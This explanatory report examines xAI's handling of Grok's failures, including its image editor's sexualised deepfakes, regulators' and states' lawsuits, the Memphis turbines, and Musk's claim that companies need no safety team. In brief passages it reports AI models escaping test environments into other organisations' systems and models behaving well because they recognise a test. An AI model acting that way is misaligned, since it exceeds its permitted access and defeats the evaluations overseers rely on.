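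xAI attributed the first two episodes to people acting without approval and called the effect of the July update unintended. But it launched the image editor on purpose, and Musk promoted it. The problem with the editor also took the longest to fix, although its harm was the most visible. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed, but a company has less reason to fix a harmful feature quickly when it may also be bringing in users.

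xAI sold Grok partly on having fewer limits. Musk said that fewer guardrails made it "maximally truth-seeking", and it offered an "Unhinged Mode" that was meant to be offensive, as Nolan reported. This helps explain July and December, since an employee who proposed a stricter filter would have been arguing against a selling point. It doesn't explain February or May, when somebody secretly added an instruction about what Grok should say.

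### xAI's defence

xAI's strongest point is its openness about system prompts. Users could check the February instruction and read the new line about media bias in July. But a published prompt reveals only part of the product. The retired instructions that caused the July failure came in through other code, and xAI had to investigate to find them.

xAI can also say that it reversed the text failures quickly, two of them within a day. Speed is a real safeguard when a fault produces offensive posts that the company can delete. It protects people less when the fault produces pictures of them, because others can save and share the copies.

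Musk's broader view is that Grok should give unfiltered answers, limited only by the law, and that stricter rules amount to censorship. This view has some merit when a chatbot refuses to answer a lawful political question, though by that standard the February instruction was itself censorship. His view is harder to apply to an edited photograph, because the person harmed is neither the user nor the company and never consented to the edit.

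xAI also holds users responsible. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. In November, after two US states sued SpaceX over the images, X said that the culprits had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had "acted promptly", as quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Some users certainly did look for loopholes, especially after January. In the first two weeks most had no need to, because Grok did what they asked.

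OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, described earlier, probably reached more people than any of Grok's failures did, because so many people used ChatGPT. But it mainly harmed people who had chosen to use the product, while Grok's image editor also harmed people who had only posted a photograph. OpenAI blamed its own tests and its decision to launch, whereas xAI mostly attributed Grok's failures to a rogue edit, old code or the behaviour of its users.

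## What have regulators, courts and investors made of xAI's claims?

Regulators and courts can check xAI's explanations for Grok's failures against internal records, which journalists and researchers can't force a company to hand over. By early December 2026, neither Ofcom, the British media regulator, nor the European Commission had decided whether X broke the law over Grok. In the United States, three states sued within nine days.

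| Who is acting | What is at issue | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Whether X protected people from illegal content | Ofcom narrowed its investigation on 14 October |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Investigation open since 26 January |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Use of people's personal data to make sexualised images | Inquiry opened in February |
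| Paris prosecutors | Possible crimes connected with X and Grok | Search of X's offices in February, suspicions about motive reported in March |
| California | Intimate images made without consent, and images of children | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter in January |
| Virginia and Oregon | Misleading consumers about Grok's safety | Lawsuits of 23 November |
| New Mexico | Unfair business practices and inadequate safeguards | Lawsuit of 1 December |
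| NAACP and others | Gas turbines without a permit | Justice Department asked to join the case in July |

### Decisions so far

The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, in a case that did not concern Grok. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the fine followed a two-year investigation and that the Commission objected, among other things, that X's blue checkmarks could expose users to scams. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

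If the Grok investigation also takes two years, it will end in January 2028. xAI launched three models between July and September 2026, so the Commission could rule on a product that xAI has since replaced many times. A late ruling could still discourage other companies from taking the same risk, but it would do little for people whose pictures spread in January 2026.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January and lifting them within weeks. A ban puts immediate pressure on a company but also blocks harmless uses of its product. X announced its broadest restriction on editing pictures of real people on 14 January, a few days after the bans and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The timing suggests that official pressure helped, but X may have acted because of the public outcry.

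### Ofcom's investigation

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. X could breach these duties without intending anyone to make illegal images. Musk's statement that he was not aware of any naked underage images is a weak defence because the Act requires companies to assess such risks in advance.

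Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). By October it had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. The fault arose only in specific conditions and was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed it immediately. To concentrate on illegal content, Ofcom then set aside the part of its investigation about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding. The investigation still covers child abuse images because they are illegal.

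X has also reviewed reports of suspected hate and terrorist content faster, meeting targets it had agreed with Ofcom, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled such content. Even so, X appears to respond when a regulator gives it a specific fault to fix or a number to meet, though the broader duty to anticipate harm is harder to turn into a target.

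On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate Grok's separate app and website for producing illegal images, because the Act doesn't cover images made in that way. This leaves a large gap in the investigation, which covers the part of Grok that the company restricted in January but not the app and website, which the company left open.

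Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to block the site in Britain. Before it can fine X, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company reply. It had not done so when it last updated the case in October, but it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year.

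### The European Commission, Ireland and France

The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess serious risks every year, and also before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This limits how quickly a company can launch such a feature, because releasing it before the assessment would break the law even if nothing went wrong.

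*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions or assesses Grok as a risk. In one report, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Its measures to protect minors were mostly age checks and controls on what children could access. Those measures do little for a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else gives to Grok.

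Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and the social network X. She concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. X might argue that Grok is a different service and so did not belong in its reports. Vergnolle favours vigorous enforcement, and the Commission may interpret the law differently. But if it let X leave Grok out, other platforms could avoid assessing their riskiest features by assigning them to a sister company.

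The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Any large fine would probably cause a dispute with the US administration, which has been pressing European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly. In September the Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the earlier fine. The EU has also passed a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best response when the Commission has yet to enforce existing rules.

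Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X under EU privacy law because X's European business is based in Dublin. Its inquiry is based on the idea that a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis for processing it. This protects people who never signed up to X, which is useful because most of the victims were strangers to the person typing the request. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

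The French case is criminal. Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and in March a Le Monde article cited by Vergnolle reported that they suspected Musk had encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. SpaceX agreed to buy xAI, which owned X, about a month after the surge in images began, so a higher valuation could have mattered. That timing doesn't show why Musk promoted the feature, and he may simply have found the pictures funny.

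### California's cease-and-desist letter

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation the same week X announced its restrictions. On 16 January he demanded that xAI stop creating the images or helping others create them, and confirm within five days what it was doing to address them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites a state law against sexually explicit digital images made without consent, criminal laws on child abuse images, and a general law against unfair business practices. Later that month, 35 attorneys general together pressed xAI to do more.

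A cease-and-desist letter sets out what an official believes the law requires, but it isn't a court order. Bonta described the material as "potentially illegal". The letter's main legal value may be that xAI would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the problem if it continued to allow the images. Grok still produced sexualised pictures in the second Reuters test described above, nearly two weeks after the letter, although they may not all have been illegal.

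### The states' lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 23 November, the first by US states over Grok's images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). They are suing several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX, X and xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states rely on consumer protection law. Virginia's main claim under that law is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

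Virginia calls the January announcement about revealing clothes false or misleading, because people could still make such images in Grok's app and on its website. The company could reply that the announcement covered only Grok on X. A court would then have to consider how ordinary users would have understood it. Told that Grok would no longer undress real people, they might reasonably have assumed this applied to Grok everywhere.

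The states also criticise the product's design. Virginia says most major developers built their products to prevent the creation of sexualised images without consent, while Musk's companies chose not to. It calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", and says that limiting the tool to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. It cites Grok's published system prompt, which instructed the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was under age.

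That sentence about "girl" can be read innocently, since people often use the word for adult women. But it is riskier in a tool that can undress a person in a photograph, because a mistake about age could produce a child abuse image. Publishing system prompts is one of xAI's better safety practices, but if the published text helps Virginia win in court, other companies may decide to keep theirs secret.

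A deception claim suits a user who relied on a false promise of safety, but a woman in an edited photograph may never have read anything xAI said. A product liability claim suits her better, because in many states a manufacturer can be responsible when a badly designed product injures a bystander. Plaintiffs usually have to show that a safer design was feasible, and the refusals of rival chatbots in the Reuters tests would be useful evidence of that.

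New Mexico's 83-page complaint names Musk himself as well as xAI and SpaceX, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026). The state says employees, testers and users repeatedly warned about Grok's inadequate safeguards. It also says the companies failed to enforce age checks and trained Grok on children's personal data and photographs, according to *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (The Express Tribune, 2026), whose headline misnames the state.

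The alleged warnings could become the most important part of the case. If dated messages show that staff described the danger before the launch and managers went ahead anyway, xAI could no longer claim that clever users had taken it by surprise. To hold Musk personally responsible, New Mexico would probably also need evidence of what he knew and decided. His public promotion of the image tool shows that he supported it, but not that he rejected a particular safeguard.

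Private plaintiffs and the city of Baltimore have also sued. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that somebody used Grok to turn their childhood photographs into abuse material. Vergnolle also cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images and left out "industry-standard guardrails". The accusation about training data would need particularly strong evidence, because a model can produce such images by combining what it learned from legal pictures of children and legal pictures of adults.

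### What the states could win

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico for $5,000, so the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a court counted misleading statements and found ten of them, Virginia would get $25,000. If it counted images instead, and 1% of CCDH's estimated 3 million sexualised images involved Virginians, the maximum would be $75 million. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published a breakdown by state. Virginia would also have to prove that the violations were wilful.

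The other remedies could matter more. All three states want the companies to give up their profits from the alleged violations, and want court orders against further ones. An order could require working filters in the app and on the website as well as on X. Its effect would also last longer than a fine's, because a company that breaks a court order can face new penalties without the state proving its whole case again.

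xAI says that sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, and that it improved its protections promptly. It says it acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards, and notifies the police. This defence fits the users who later looked for loopholes better than it fits the first two weeks, when few needed one.

A likely defence is Section 230, the US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It doesn't cover content that the company helped to create. xAI could argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea, while Grok was only a tool. The states could answer that Grok made every alteration and, on X, posted the picture from its own account. Courts have had few chances to apply the law, which dates from 1996, to a chatbot that both generates pictures and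 posts them.

Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on news reports. This makes them weaker as independent confirmation, since a state that repeats a newspaper's finding has not verified it. But if the cases reach discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents, xAI would have to show when it tested the image editor, what it found, and who approved the launch.

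Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of endangering children through ChatGPT and misleading parents about its safety. That weakens the idea that the states are singling Musk out. The lawsuits alone are also no basis for ranking xAI below OpenAI, because both companies are accused of misleading the public about risks to children and no court has yet decided either set of claims.

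SpaceX missed a New York City Council hearing on AI safety and testified in October only after the council subpoenaed it, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). xAI asks the public to trust safety decisions it makes in private, so an unwillingness to discuss them publicly counts against it, although a company can miss one hearing for innocent reasons and a city council has little authority over how companies train models.

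### What SpaceX told its investors

A company can emphasise whatever makes it look good in a press statement, but if it sells shares, it can be sued for hiding an important risk. Its lawyers therefore tend to list every danger they can think of in its securities filings. A warning in a filing can show which problems the company was taking seriously, though it isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

In an October filing, SpaceX told investors that Virginia was considering legal action over Grok, Stanciuc reported. When Virginia sued a month later, the company said publicly that it had acted promptly against misuse. Both statements can be true, since a company can expect a lawsuit and still believe it behaved well. xAI had answered Reuters in January with "Legacy Media Lies", but the filing shows that SpaceX took the legal threat more seriously than that.

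SpaceX's listing documents also reportedly included a reserve of more than $500 million for legal claims. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records such a reserve when a loss is probable and the company can estimate its size. Without a breakdown by case, the total doesn't show how much SpaceX expected Grok's images to cost. For scale, Virginia would need to prove 200,000 wilful violations to win $500 million at the rate it is seeking.

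Investors still put $75 billion into SpaceX's listing in June, and $500 million is about 0.7% of that. The shares rose on the first day, which suggests that the threat of fines put little pressure on xAI through the share price. The rise doesn't show that investors had examined Grok's safety and approved of it, since they were also buying the leading rocket company and a large satellite business. An AI company that belongs to a much larger group can make expensive mistakes with little effect on its owners.

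### The gas turbines near Memphis

xAI's data centres have raised the same conflict between speed and precaution in a more familiar industry. The company built its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and brought in gas turbines because it wanted electricity sooner than the local grid could supply it. It later used turbines across the state line in Mississippi to power a $20 billion data centre. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma, and companies normally need a permit before they install large ones.

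xAI's position has been that its turbines were temporary, and that temporary equipment did not need such a permit during its first year. Local officials in Memphis accepted this at first, and in July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups reject the exemption. In a lawsuit over the Mississippi site, they say that xAI is illegally running dozens of turbines near homes, schools and churches, in violation of the federal Clean Air Act. Cook and Chan report that the groups also say the power plant creates health risks for families in northern Mississippi and Memphis.

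A company might build first and argue about permits later because waiting for a permit could easily cost more than being caught without one. If a $20 billion data centre loses a fifth of its value each year as its chips age, each idle month costs about $330 million. The maximum federal penalty for breaking the Clean Air Act is a little over $120,000 a day for each violation. If a court treated 24 turbines as 24 separate violations and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be just under $90 million a month, and courts often impose less.

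This calculation leaves out the harm to the neighbours, who breathe the exhaust but don't share in the profits. A permit process requires the company to estimate its emissions and fit suitable controls before it starts. This is equivalent to testing a model before release. In both cases, checking afterwards is less useful, because by then the company has spent the money and customers depend on the service.

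In July 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case on xAI's side, arguing that the data centre matters to national security. The government has an interest in having powerful AI built in the United States, and the Pentagon uses Grok. But the same argument would apply to almost any large American data centre. If courts accepted it without asking whether the government needed this particular plant at this time, companies in a hurry could treat pollution permits as optional. The department would have a stronger case if it explained how national security would suffer if xAI had to fit better pollution controls or run fewer turbines until it had a permit.

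### The federal government as a customer

US agencies were buying Grok while other officials were investigating it. In July 2025, less than a week after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same limit. That September, the agency that handles federal purchasing agreed to offer Grok to government departments for 42 cents each. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would soon operate inside the Pentagon's networks.

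Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon contract, citing Grok's offensive answers and the possibility that Musk had benefited improperly from his work for the government. The consumer group Public Citizen and other organisations asked the White House budget office to bar agencies from using Grok. They argued that Grok did not meet the Trump administration's own requirement that government AI be truthful and politically neutral. The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump supports their concern, although xAI soon removed that instruction.

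The purchases are some evidence in xAI's favour, since the Pentagon has security specialists and can test a model in ways that the public can't. But Grok could be suitable for summarising documents in a government office and still be unsafe as an image editor that responds to strangers on X. Price and a wish for several suppliers may also have influenced the decision. To use the contracts as proof of safety, xAI would need to show which tests the agencies ran on Grok, what the results were, and whether a poor result could have stopped the purchase.

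## Does a company need a separate safety team?

New Mexico says in its lawsuit that employees repeatedly warned xAI about Grok's weak safeguards. Such warnings are more likely to change a release if someone at the company is responsible for acting on them. In February 2026 a former employee said that xAI had let its safety team go (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, The Verge). Musk replied that the company didn't need one.

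Musk was answering Zvi Mowshowitz, who had posted extracts on X from Field's article. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that this was better than "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket. He added that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule most to fly astronauts.

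### Who was left at xAI

Half of xAI's 12 co-founders had left by mid-February. One was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety efforts, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-March only two remained, and Musk said he was rebuilding the company from the ground up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

People may have left xAI for many reasons. SpaceX had just bought the company with its own shares, so employees who owned part of xAI could afford to start something new, and several did. Musk said xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Electrek (2026) reported that he also told a staff meeting that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones.

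Field spoke to two anonymous former employees. One said little safety review remained beyond basic filters for things like child abuse images, and that this partly explained Grok's turn towards sexual content. He also said staff made many release decisions in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company. The other said engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He thought Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship and therefore wanted a more "unhinged" model.

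Both sources were disappointed with xAI when they left, and two people can't speak for a whole company. But in his reply, Musk did not deny what they said about the missing team or the unreviewed changes. The organisation chart he published also listed no safety team among its four areas: the main Grok model and voice; coding; images and video; and Macrohard, a project to simulate entire companies. A small safety group could have existed inside one of these. Someone was doing safety work by August, when SpaceXAI published its safety results for Grok 4.6. The company has not said how many people do this work, or whether any of them can stop a release.

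### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's stock market listing, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Kim had joined xAI in 2024 and risen to a leading position within months. He says he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety, and that this "virtually guaranteed" it would break the law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The dangers he named ranged from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

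Kim says that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safety measures Kim proposed and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give xAI's leaders a presentation on safety. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions about these allegations, and a complaint gives only one side of a dismissal. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he has both a professional and a financial interest in the subject.

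Kim's account of Musk differs from the one in The Verge. Kim says Musk expected xAI to test its models properly and that Ba ignored those instructions. Both accounts could be accurate if Musk wanted tests for catastrophic risks but disliked limits on what Grok could say. If Kim is right, Musk's support for safety was not enough, because Ba, the manager between him and Kim, was also responsible for getting research done quickly. Kim never got to give the presentation that was his only way around Ba.

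Kim lost his job a month after xAI promised to protect staff who reported breaches of its framework, though his complaints may not have concerned the framework. xAI dropped that promise three weeks after he sued, but the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit prompted the change.

### Can a safety team be powerless?

Musk's reply amounts to an argument with four premises, the last of which he left unstated:

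- A separate safety department has no power and exists to reassure outsiders.
- Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team.
- Tesla and SpaceX nevertheless make the safest car and the safest rocket.
- A way of working that makes cars and rockets safe will also make AI models safe.

There is good evidence that a safety department can lack power. OpenAI's superalignment team struggled to get the computing power it had been promised, and the company overruled the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team in 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations'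 systems.

It doesn't follow that OpenAI would have been safer without those people. Rosie Campbell, who left when OpenAI closed the readiness team, testified in Musk's own lawsuit against the company. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that a former employee and a former board member told the court that OpenAI's push to sell products had compromised its commitment to safety. That testimony helped Musk's side, and it is hard to count the loss of a safety team against OpenAI while calling it an improvement at xAI.

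NASA's two space shuttle disasters are a better test, because official inquiries could examine the internal records. Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion. It also found that some of NASA's safety staff worked under the managers whose decisions they were supposed to check.

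The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created one, but in February 2003 it lost Columbia and another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The investigation board found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. It recommended a separate technical authority with its own funding, no responsibility for schedules or costs, and the sole power to grant exceptions to technical requirements.

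Both inquiries found something close to what Musk described, a safety department with too little power, and recommended giving it more. Neither considered it enough to make safety everybody's job. The engineers who worried about the seals and the foam already considered safety their job, but they had no way to stop a manager who was worried about the schedule.

Musk's position has some merit. A separate team that sees a product only at the end may have to either approve it or start a fight, and other engineers may come to think of safety as somebody else's problem. If the people who build a model also feel responsible for its safety, they can avoid faults that a reviewer would find too late. But as Mowshowitz points out, a company can have a safety team and still make safety everyone's responsibility. Companies have finance departments even though every employee should care about costs.

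Relying on everyone also requires that people feel free to speak up. Suppose 20 employees notice a fault, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. There is then a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If fear for their jobs, or the assumption that a colleague will report it, lowers each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. One of Field's sources said that at xAI "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". If many others at the company felt the same way, xAI was badly suited to the system Musk described.

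### Musk's testimony

An independent safety team is supposed to resist the pressure to make money, which Musk described under oath in the spring of 2026. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, he said that people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, he said that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe.

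OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then asked about xAI. Musk agreed that being a for-profit company "creates some safety risk" and that xAI has this risk too, Bloomberg reported. His answer was candid, but it undermines his reply to Mowshowitz. If the need to make money distorts a company's judgement about safety, it probably distorts the judgement of everyone whose work or shares depend on the product. In that case, the company needs at least a few people whose success doesn't depend on the next launch.

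Savitt argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. In 2017 the founders considered a for-profit subsidiary that would have given Musk a majority interest and four of the 12 board seats, and three of the other founders one seat each. Musk told the jury that he expected new investors to dilute his majority quickly.

Musk also had to explain why he had called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" The question was a little unfair, since "safety card" is an informal name and xAI calls its own documents model cards. But xAI had published several by then, and Musk, its chief executive, did not seem to recognise the idea.

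The trial settled nothing about either company's safety. The judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, Fortune (2026) reported, and the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury reached its verdict in less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Do Tesla and SpaceX manage without one?

Taken literally, Musk's claim about Tesla is wrong. Teslarati's *Tesla outlines plan to become safest car factory in the world* describes a Tesla vice president for environment, health and safety, although her job concerned factories and Musk was probably thinking of cars.

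His claim about SpaceX is wrong even if he meant only rockets. For years SpaceX has had a vice president for build and flight reliability. Hans Koenigsmann held the post until 2021, when William Gerstenmaier, who used to run human spaceflight at NASA, succeeded him. Mowshowitz says, without citing a source, that SpaceX also has teams for flight safety and for mission assurance (checking that a rocket is ready to fly). SpaceX employs safety specialists, though it may well also expect every engineer to think about safety.

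Outsiders also check SpaceX's work. NASA spent years reviewing Dragon's design and tests before it certified the capsule for regular crew flights in 2020. It required the estimated chance of losing the crew to be no higher than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches to protect people on the ground and in the air, and it can ground a rocket after an accident. In July 2024 it grounded Falcon 9, the company's main rocket, for about two weeks after an engine problem in space. Congress has largely kept the FAA from regulating the safety of the people on board.

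Musk's admiration for Dragon is based on the judgement of NASA, a customer that had the expertise to inspect the spacecraft and could refuse to fly on it. xAI has no customer or regulator with comparable authority over Grok.

### Safe for whom?

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is exceptionally reliable. By the end of 2025 it had flown more than 500 times. Two of those flights lost their main cargo, in 2015 and 2024, and another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad in 2016 during preparations for a test. The in-flight failure rate is below 0.4%, compared with 1.5% for the Space Shuttle, which was lost on 2 of its 135 flights. Most Falcon 9 flights carry only satellites, which has let SpaceX find and fix faults without risking a crew.

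Dragon's crewed record is also perfect so far, but much shorter, at about 20 flights. A capsule with a 1 in 50 chance of killing its crew on each flight would still complete 20 flights without a death about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). A record this short can't show that the risk is as low as 1 in 270, so NASA also has to rely on tests and engineering analysis.

SpaceX has a better safety record with its cargo than with its workers. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 injuries that had not previously been made public, including crushed limbs, amputations, electrocutions and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency about reaching Mars. SpaceX did not comment at the time, but according to Claims Journal it has defended its record elsewhere and says it trains workers extensively. The total is hard to judge without the number of workers, but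 Reuters also found that the company's site near Brownsville, Texas, had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with an industry average of 0.8. The site was testing a new rocket as well as manufacturing it, which may explain some of the gap.

That rocket, Starship, has also endangered people who don't work for SpaceX. Its first full test flight, in April 2023, wrecked the launch pad and threw concrete over the surrounding area. The FAA required 63 corrective actions before the next flight. In January 2025 another Starship broke up and dropped debris around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course. SpaceX deliberately tests early and learns from what breaks. This is sensible when only an empty rocket is at risk, but people under its flight path never agreed to be put at risk.

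In September 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009 over two Falcon launches in 2023. It said SpaceX had used a control room and a fuel facility without approval, and had skipped a required check with its launch team two hours before lift-off. Musk called the fines regulatory overreach. Neither launch hurt anyone, so the company may have judged the physical risk correctly, but it did not wait for the regulator's approval.

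SpaceX has protected astronauts and cargo better than workers and bystanders. A failed flight costs the company a rocket and a customer, and NASA inspects the work, while injuries to workers and bystanders cost it much less. If a shared sense of responsibility were the main reason for Falcon 9's reliability, it should have protected the workers too.

Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, is a smaller example of why outsiders ask for records. In September 2023 Musk wrote that no monkey had died from a Neuralink implant and that the company had chosen animals already close to death for its early tests. WIRED then described veterinary records from the University of California, Davis, where Neuralink had run experiments. According to the records, staff had put down several monkeys after complications that included partial paralysis and brain swelling. Some of these complications may have come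 from the surgery rather than the implant, which would make Musk's claim about the deaths narrowly defensible. The US Department of Agriculture found no breaches of animal research rules except a 2019 incident that had already been reported to it.

### From rockets to AI models

When a rocket fails, it usually fails within minutes, on camera, while its sensors record what went wrong. Everyone at the company knows about the failure, and the company can't sell another launch until its engineers have fixed the problem. In these conditions it makes sense to rely heavily on the people who build the product.

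Some AI failures resemble this. When Grok praised Hitler, it did so in public, and xAI removed the code within a day. But a model that helps someone plan a poisoning may do so in a private conversation that nobody at the company reads. A model can also behave well in a test because it recognises the test, which a rocket engine can't do. Somebody has to look for these faults, and an engineer with a launch next week has little time or reason to.

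A safety team doesn't guarantee that a company will find faults in time. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. Mascellino mentions no such disclosure from xAI. Grok may never have done anything similar, xAI may not have looked as hard, or it may have chosen not to report what it found. Outsiders can't tell which, and that is a large part of the case for a dedicated team and an outside auditor.

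Musk has since agreed to have both by personally signing the White House accord. SpaceX is due to form its internal team by the end of December, and the team has to check that safety controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

The accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not require that this team be able to stop a release. SpaceX could therefore meet the deadline by setting up the kind of powerless department that Musk mocked in February. To give the team real authority, SpaceX could follow the advice NASA received after Columbia by funding the team from a budget that product managers don't control and giving it the power to refuse exceptions to safety rules. Musk, who controls SpaceX, could still overrule the team.

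## Do the crash data support Tesla's safety claims?

People can count car crashes, so Tesla's safety claims are easier to test than most claims about chatbots. Musk has cited Tesla's cars as proof that his companies don't need a safety team, and Tesla regularly publishes how far its cars travel between crashes. But a fair comparison requires similar drivers, cars and roads, which are hard to find.

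### What Tesla claims

Tesla has two driver assistance systems. Autopilot, the older one, mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also change lanes, respond to traffic lights, cross roundabouts and make turns. The driver still has to supervise. If the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention, FSD slows the car to a stop, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European regulators.

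Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot in late 2022 and called the evidence that the company's systems save lives "incontrovertible". For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*.

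The claims for FSD are similar. By February 2026, cars using it in the United States and Canada had been in 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Electrek reported that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, about eight times as often. Tesla's executives have used other figures. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote, in a letter that Markey's office (2026) published in June, that Tesla's finance chief had called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one. Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", which would make FSD just under seven times safer.

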